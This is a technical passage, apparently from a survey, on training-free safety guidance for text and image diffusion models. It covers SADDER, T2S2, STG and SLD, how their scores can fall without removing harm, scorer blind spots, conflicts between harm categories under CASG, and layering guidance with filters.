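Text guidance can compare a score with a threshold to decide where to intervene, as image guidance does. SADDER centres its score on the midpoint, so the threshold is always zero and there is no τ to tune. The strength η still varies, from 100 to 10,000 in the main SADDER experiments on masked models and up to 150,000 on uniform-state models. The harmful direction is also specific to one layer of one network, whereas a detector such as NudeNet can score images from any generator.

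Guidance can also revise a text sample during denoising, but timing matters more than it does for images. Image guidance can alter any part of the latent even at a late step, whereas guidance in a masked text model must act on a position before the sampler fills it. Yusuf and colleagues found that the share of open gates generally rose as the text took shape, but they measured this on uniform-state models. If masked models behave similarly, the signal is weakest when the sampler makes its first permanent choices, which is a reason to begin with a warm-up that needs no gate.

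Another remedy is to turn suspicious tokens back into blanks and predict them again. Adding this step to the warm-up version on LLaDA cut the unsafe rate on RTP from 31.2% to 27.2% but raised the number of network evaluations from 32 to 40. It made no difference on BeaverTails.

Uniform-state models can replace tokens without this extra step, but the gate did not always help with these models either. On UDLM, SADDER cut the unsafe rate from 68.5% to 45.9%, slightly below SAD's best result of 47.4%. On Duo, SAD cut the rate from 51.3% to 41.1%, while SADDER cut it to 43.6% at the same strength. However, SADDER's continuations of harmless prompts stayed closer to the human originals.

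## How the guidance fails and what reduces the failures

### A lower score but the same harm

Guidance can lower a scorer's output without changing the image in the intended way. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, to steer a diffusion model towards pictures of an indigo bird. In one run the guidance failed even though the classifier's loss fell to a low level. In safety guidance, the warning sign is a harm score that falls without a matching improvement in an independent judge's ratings.

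Shen and colleagues blame adversarial gradients, which lower the loss through tiny changes that have little to do with the target. To show them, they started with a random background and followed a classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps without a diffusion model. A classifier trained on noisy images produced something that looked like the target bird, but the off-the-shelf ResNet-50 did not.

Training on noisy images helps because it averages the classifier's output over many small disturbances. Shen and colleagues prove that if a loss is bounded by C, its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a slope of at most 0.8 · C/σ. With C = 1, this limit rises from 1.6 at σ = 0.5 to 16 at σ = 0.05, so smoothing gives less protection against steep slopes as the noise falls. A detector that scores the clean-image estimate does not get this smoothing.

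One remedy is to average the gradient over copies of the estimated image that have been randomly shifted, resized, recoloured or partly covered. Suppose the true harm rises with a slope of 1 and the detector adds a ripple of amplitude 0.01 and angular frequency 1,000. The ripple hardly changes the score, but the slope now varies between −9 and 11, so the gradient points the wrong way in places. Averaging over all shifts of up to 0.01 in either direction narrows the slope's range to 0.46–1.54. Ten random shifts would not be enough here, since they would leave a typical error of about 2.2.

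With real images, ten altered copies were enough for the target's colour and shape to appear in ResNet-50's gradients. The scorer must process all ten, but the program can sum their gradients and backpropagate through the decoder and the diffusion network only once.

Shen and colleagues combined this averaging with an adaptive step size and used CLIP to guide an ImageNet model towards text descriptions. Their images had a CLIP score of 27.7, compared with 25.9 for the best competing method. They computed the score with a larger CLIP model than the one that guided the images, to avoid rewarding adversarial images. The experiment did not show how much of the gain came from the averaging, and it did not involve harmful content. Shen and colleagues say that no method can completely remove adversarial gradients without training.

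Adversarial training goes further by altering images to fool a classifier and training the classifier to label them correctly anyway. According to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), following the gradient of such a robust classifier adds features that people recognise, while following an ordinary classifier's gradient leads to imperceptible and meaningless changes. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) also trains its guiding classifier this way.

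Sahu and colleagues similarly recommend, on theoretical grounds, choosing a classifier for its smoothness as well as its accuracy. Neither Na and colleagues nor Sakurai and colleagues tested a robust scorer. Training one to detect nudity would require labelled images, which off-the-shelf guidance is meant to avoid.

### Damaged images and lost meaning

An update can also move the latent or the text embedding into a region unlike anything in the training data, where the network's predictions are unreliable. The signs are fine texture, blur, garish colours or a missing subject.

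*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that DNO, a method that optimises images or noise with the gradient of a reward model, fills images with high-frequency patterns that exploit the reward model's blind spots, and the images' visible quality collapses. *MIRA* (2025) reports unnatural, oversaturated images from the same kind of optimisation. Modular Energy Steering, a safeguard, added fine texture to images on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and nearly doubled FID on Stable Diffusion 3.

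Changing the embedding can also damage the meaning of the prompt. T2S2's objective penalises similarity to a prohibited concept but does not reward keeping the rest of the prompt. Sakurai and colleagues explain that if the concept is closely tied to the main subject, the easiest way to lower the score can be to abandon the subject. The result is an abstract texture or an unrelated object instead of, say, a clothed person. A nudity detector would pass such an image, so the defense success rate does not reflect this failure.

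They attribute the blur and banding in other images to the way T2S2 optimises one step at a time, with changes to the embedding building up from one restart to the next.

#### Limiting the size of an update

STG's raw gradient produces its largest updates where the score is steepest, which may be exactly where the detector is least reliable. DATE avoids this by giving every update the same length. Shen and colleagues go further with a rule based on the Polyak step size:

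update = η · (‖ε_θ‖ / ‖g‖²) · g

Here g is the gradient of the loss and η is a constant. If the gradient becomes ten times as long, STG's update also becomes ten times as long, DATE's stays the same length, and this update shrinks to a tenth of its length.

The rule has a drawback for safety, because a nearly flat score produces a very large update. If a detector finds nothing, the gradient is zero and the formula is undefined, so a safeguard would have to check the threshold first. Shen and colleagues introduced the rule to speed up guidance that was too weak, for instance when they wanted faces turned left and the model mostly drew them turned right.

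#### Low-rank updates

T2S2's low-rank updates balanced safety and image quality better than unrestricted updates did. Sakurai and colleagues suggest that unrestricted optimisation overfits to particular noise patterns. But a low rank limits only the number of directions in which the embedding can move, not how far it can move.

The optimiser's weight decay is supposed to keep the change small, but it has little effect at the settings in the paper. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a decay of 0.01, it shrinks the two matrices by 0.05% per step, or just over 1% over the 25 steps that the high budget allows. The learning rate and the number of steps must therefore be the main limits on the change.

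Limiting distance does not guarantee similar images either. *MIRA* proves that two starting noises can be close together while the distributions of images they produce are far apart, so it constrains the images directly. Text embeddings could have the same problem, since a small change to an embedding may change the image a great deal. Sakurai and colleagues likewise call for stronger constraints on what the image should preserve.

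#### Early release

Another option is to stop guidance before sampling ends, so that the last steps only denoise. With 50 steps and γ = 0.8, Na and colleagues make no updates after step 45. In SDG, the sampler then uses the model's ordinary score, and the network may remove stray texture. In STG, guidance still partly affects the last steps because the altered embedding stays in place.

Restoring the original embedding for the last steps might recover some detail but could also bring back some of the harmful content. Na and colleagues did not test either form of release separately. The clearest support comes from text, where SAD worked best when it acted only in the first quarter of sampling.

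### Blind spots and bias in the scorer

A scorer that evaluates the image can work even when the prompt is worded indirectly. At its high budget, T2S2 removed the target characters even when Sakurai and colleagues used prompts such as "A famous mouse character from an old American animation".

Sakurai and colleagues report that T2S2 sometimes missed nudity when the prompt was indirect or adversarial. Shen and colleagues found that none of the CLIP-guided methods they tested could follow prompts with spatial phrases such as "left to" or "below", and they attribute this to CLIP itself. A CLIP score for violence may therefore barely distinguish a gun pointed at someone from a gun lying next to them.

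The opposite error is to alter harmless images that resemble a prohibited concept. To reduce both errors, Sakurai and colleagues suggest a stronger vision-language model or several scorers together. With several scorers, the rule for combining them matters. Suppose two scorers each miss 20% of harmful images and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent:

| Intervene if | Harmful images missed | Harmless images flagged |
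|---|---|---|
| One scorer on its own flags the image | 20% | 5% |
| Either of two scorers flags it | 4% | 9.75% |
| Both scorers flag it | 36% | 0.25% |

In practice the errors overlap, so a second scorer helps less, especially if both use CLIP.

#### Who appears in the image

A scorer's associations can also change which people appear in generated images. Na and colleagues used this effect deliberately to balance the gender of nurses, but if a scorer associates a kind of harm with a particular group, guidance could unintentionally change how often that group appears.

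The choice of labels can have a similar effect. Na and colleagues' evaluation counts four body parts as nudity, including female breasts but not male ones. If a guiding score used the same labels, turning a bare-chested woman into a man would lower the score as effectively as dressing her, because a bare-chested man would score zero.

Na and colleagues acknowledge that ideas of what is safe vary with culture and context, and that STG depends on how well its safety function captures them. They did not measure whether guidance against nudity or violence changes the gender or skin colour of the people in the images. An operator could check this by generating harmless pictures of people from the same starting noise with and without the safeguard, and comparing the people in them.

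### Conflicts between kinds of harm

Most services want to prevent several kinds of harm at once, but Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Collides* that listing them all can make a safeguard much weaker. They tested keyword-based guidance, mainly SLD, on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. They used NudeNet to check the images from the sexual prompts and Q16 to check those from the violent prompts.

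| Keywords given to SLD | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

SLD almost eliminated nudity when its keywords covered only sexual content, but nearly half of the images contained nudity when the keywords covered all seven categories.

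Xiang and colleagues also argue that guidance against one harm can increase another, because the "hate" keywords raised the nudity rate from 67.2% to 72.4%. This evidence is weaker because the rise was 26 images out of 500, and a more detailed list of keywords reduced it to one image. On Stable Diffusion 3, the rate fell slightly.

The loss of protection from combining categories is much more consistent, as the supplement to *When Safety Collides* shows. These are the rates for sexual prompts:

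| Setting | No safeguard | Sexual keywords only | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, 20 default keywords | 67.2% | 3.2% | 48.8% |
| SLD, seven category names | 67.2% | 12.2% | 42.9% |
| SLD, 42 detailed keywords | 67.2% | 2.8% | 25.8% |
| SAFREE | 67.2% | 32.6% | 63.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0% | 7.8% | 18.2% |

#### Measuring the conflict

To explain the loss, Xiang and colleagues compare the direction of guidance for all categories together, g_all, with the direction for a single category, g_k. Their measure, the Category-wise Directional Retention Ratio, projects g_all onto g_k and divides the result by the length of g_all. Written out, this is simply the cosine between the two:

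CDRR_k = (g_all · g_k) / (‖g_all‖ ‖g_k‖)

A ratio of 1 means that the combined guidance points exactly in the direction needed for the category, and a negative ratio means that it points against that direction. For sexual prompts, the ratio for the sexual category was notably low, and the ratios varied from step to step.

The cosine between the average of several directions and each original direction understates how much averaging weakens the guidance, because it ignores length. Suppose the direction for sexual content is (1, 0) and the one for hate is (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.2, 0.4), which has a cosine of 0.45 with each of them. But the average is also shorter than either direction, so the push against sexual content falls from 1 to 0.2.

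SLD gives the model one text containing all the keywords rather than literally averaging the directions. Only a few of the 20 default keywords concern sex, so the combined text might be weaker against sexual content because less of it concerns sex, even if no two categories conflict. Adding neutral words to the sexual keywords would test this, but the paper reports no such experiment.

#### Choosing one category at each step

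The remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), applies only the most relevant category. With SLD, each sampling step runs as follows:

1. Predict the noise for the prompt, for the empty prompt and for each category's keywords.
2. Subtract the empty prompt's prediction from each of the others to get the directions.
3. Find the category whose direction has the highest cosine with the prompt's direction.
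4. Apply SLD with that category's keywords alone.

CASG can also choose a category for SAFREE. It uses SAFREE to filter the prompt's embedding for each category separately, then chooses the category for which the least of the embedding remains.

The main experiment used four sets of harmful prompts and counted an image as harmful if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it:

| Safeguard | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProv2 | Seconds per image |
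|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 28.2% | – |
| SLD | 12.7% | 25.2% | 15.7% | 7.1% | 4.0 |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 3.9% | 10.3 |
| SLD, category chosen by GPT-4o | 11.6% | 12.3% | 20.1% | – | – |
| SAFREE | 20.0% | 41.5% | 24.2% | 14.2% | 3.9 |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 11.8% | 4.0 |

CASG made both safeguards safer on every set and hardly changed SLD's FID and CLIP score for harmless captions. But SLD with CASG took about one second per image, more than twice as long as SLD alone, because each category needs its own noise prediction.

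GPT-4o, which chose a category from the prompt before sampling, did nearly as well on two of the three sets. Xiang and colleagues attribute its poor result on Unsafe Diffusion to ambiguous prompts and its inability to change the category during sampling.

CASG's largest gain, from 25.2% to 9.8% on T2VSafetyBench, depends partly on the wording of SLD's default keyword list. Replacing the keywords with synonyms cut SLD's rate to 14.8% without CASG, and adding CASG then lowered it only to 10.6%. An operator should therefore try a better keyword list before adding seven extra predictions.

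#### Conflicts with an image scorer

These results do not show whether gradients from image scorers conflict in the same way. The nearest evidence is the test in which Sakurai and colleagues extended T2S2's list of prohibited concepts, here with the results for every step:

| Prohibited concepts | P4D images with nudity | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 23% | 13.0 |
| Nudity, Mickey Mouse | 28% | 12.2 |
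| Nudity, Mickey Mouse, Elsa | 24% | 12.8 |
| Nudity, Mickey Mouse, Elsa, Picasso | 34% | 27.2 |

The number of concepts alone does not explain the damage, since only the artist's style had a large effect. Sakurai and colleagues suspect a lack of safe space, but the shared threshold of 0.19 could also be the cause. If many harmless images have a similarity above 0.19 to "Pablo Picasso", T2S2 will alter them whatever else is on the list. A run with Picasso as the only prohibited concept would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does not include one. If the threshold is the cause, giving each concept its own would fix the problem with little extra computation. Adding concepts takes T2S2 little extra time, because it computes the image's embedding only once per step.

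### Layering guidance with other safeguards

Guidance changes the sampling code but not the model's weights, so it protects only where the operator controls sampling. Operators can combine it with retraining and filters.

STG outperformed the other training-free safeguards on models already fine-tuned with DUO, which supports the first combination. But Na and colleagues tested STG with DUO only for violence and without a filter.

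Retraining and guidance can also have different weaknesses. In tests by Sakurai and colleagues, the fine-tuning method AdvUnlearn left nudity in only 1.3% of P4D images, compared with 5.4% for T2S2. On I2P, whose prompts were not optimised to defeat safeguards, AdvUnlearn left nudity in 9.6% of images, compared with 9.7% for the unprotected model and 3.2% for T2S2. AdvUnlearn also lowered the CLIP score for harmless captions by 2.34, over three times as much as T2S2 did. Combining the two methods might cover both kinds of prompts, but it would not undo the damage from retraining, and Sakurai and colleagues did not test the combination.

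Filtering the finished images helps most if the filter uses a different scorer from the guidance. Suppose guidance leaves 20% of images harmful. A filter that catches 80% of those would cut the share that reaches users to 4%. If the filter uses the same detector and threshold as the guidance, it will catch far fewer, because guidance has already pushed most of the images below that threshold.
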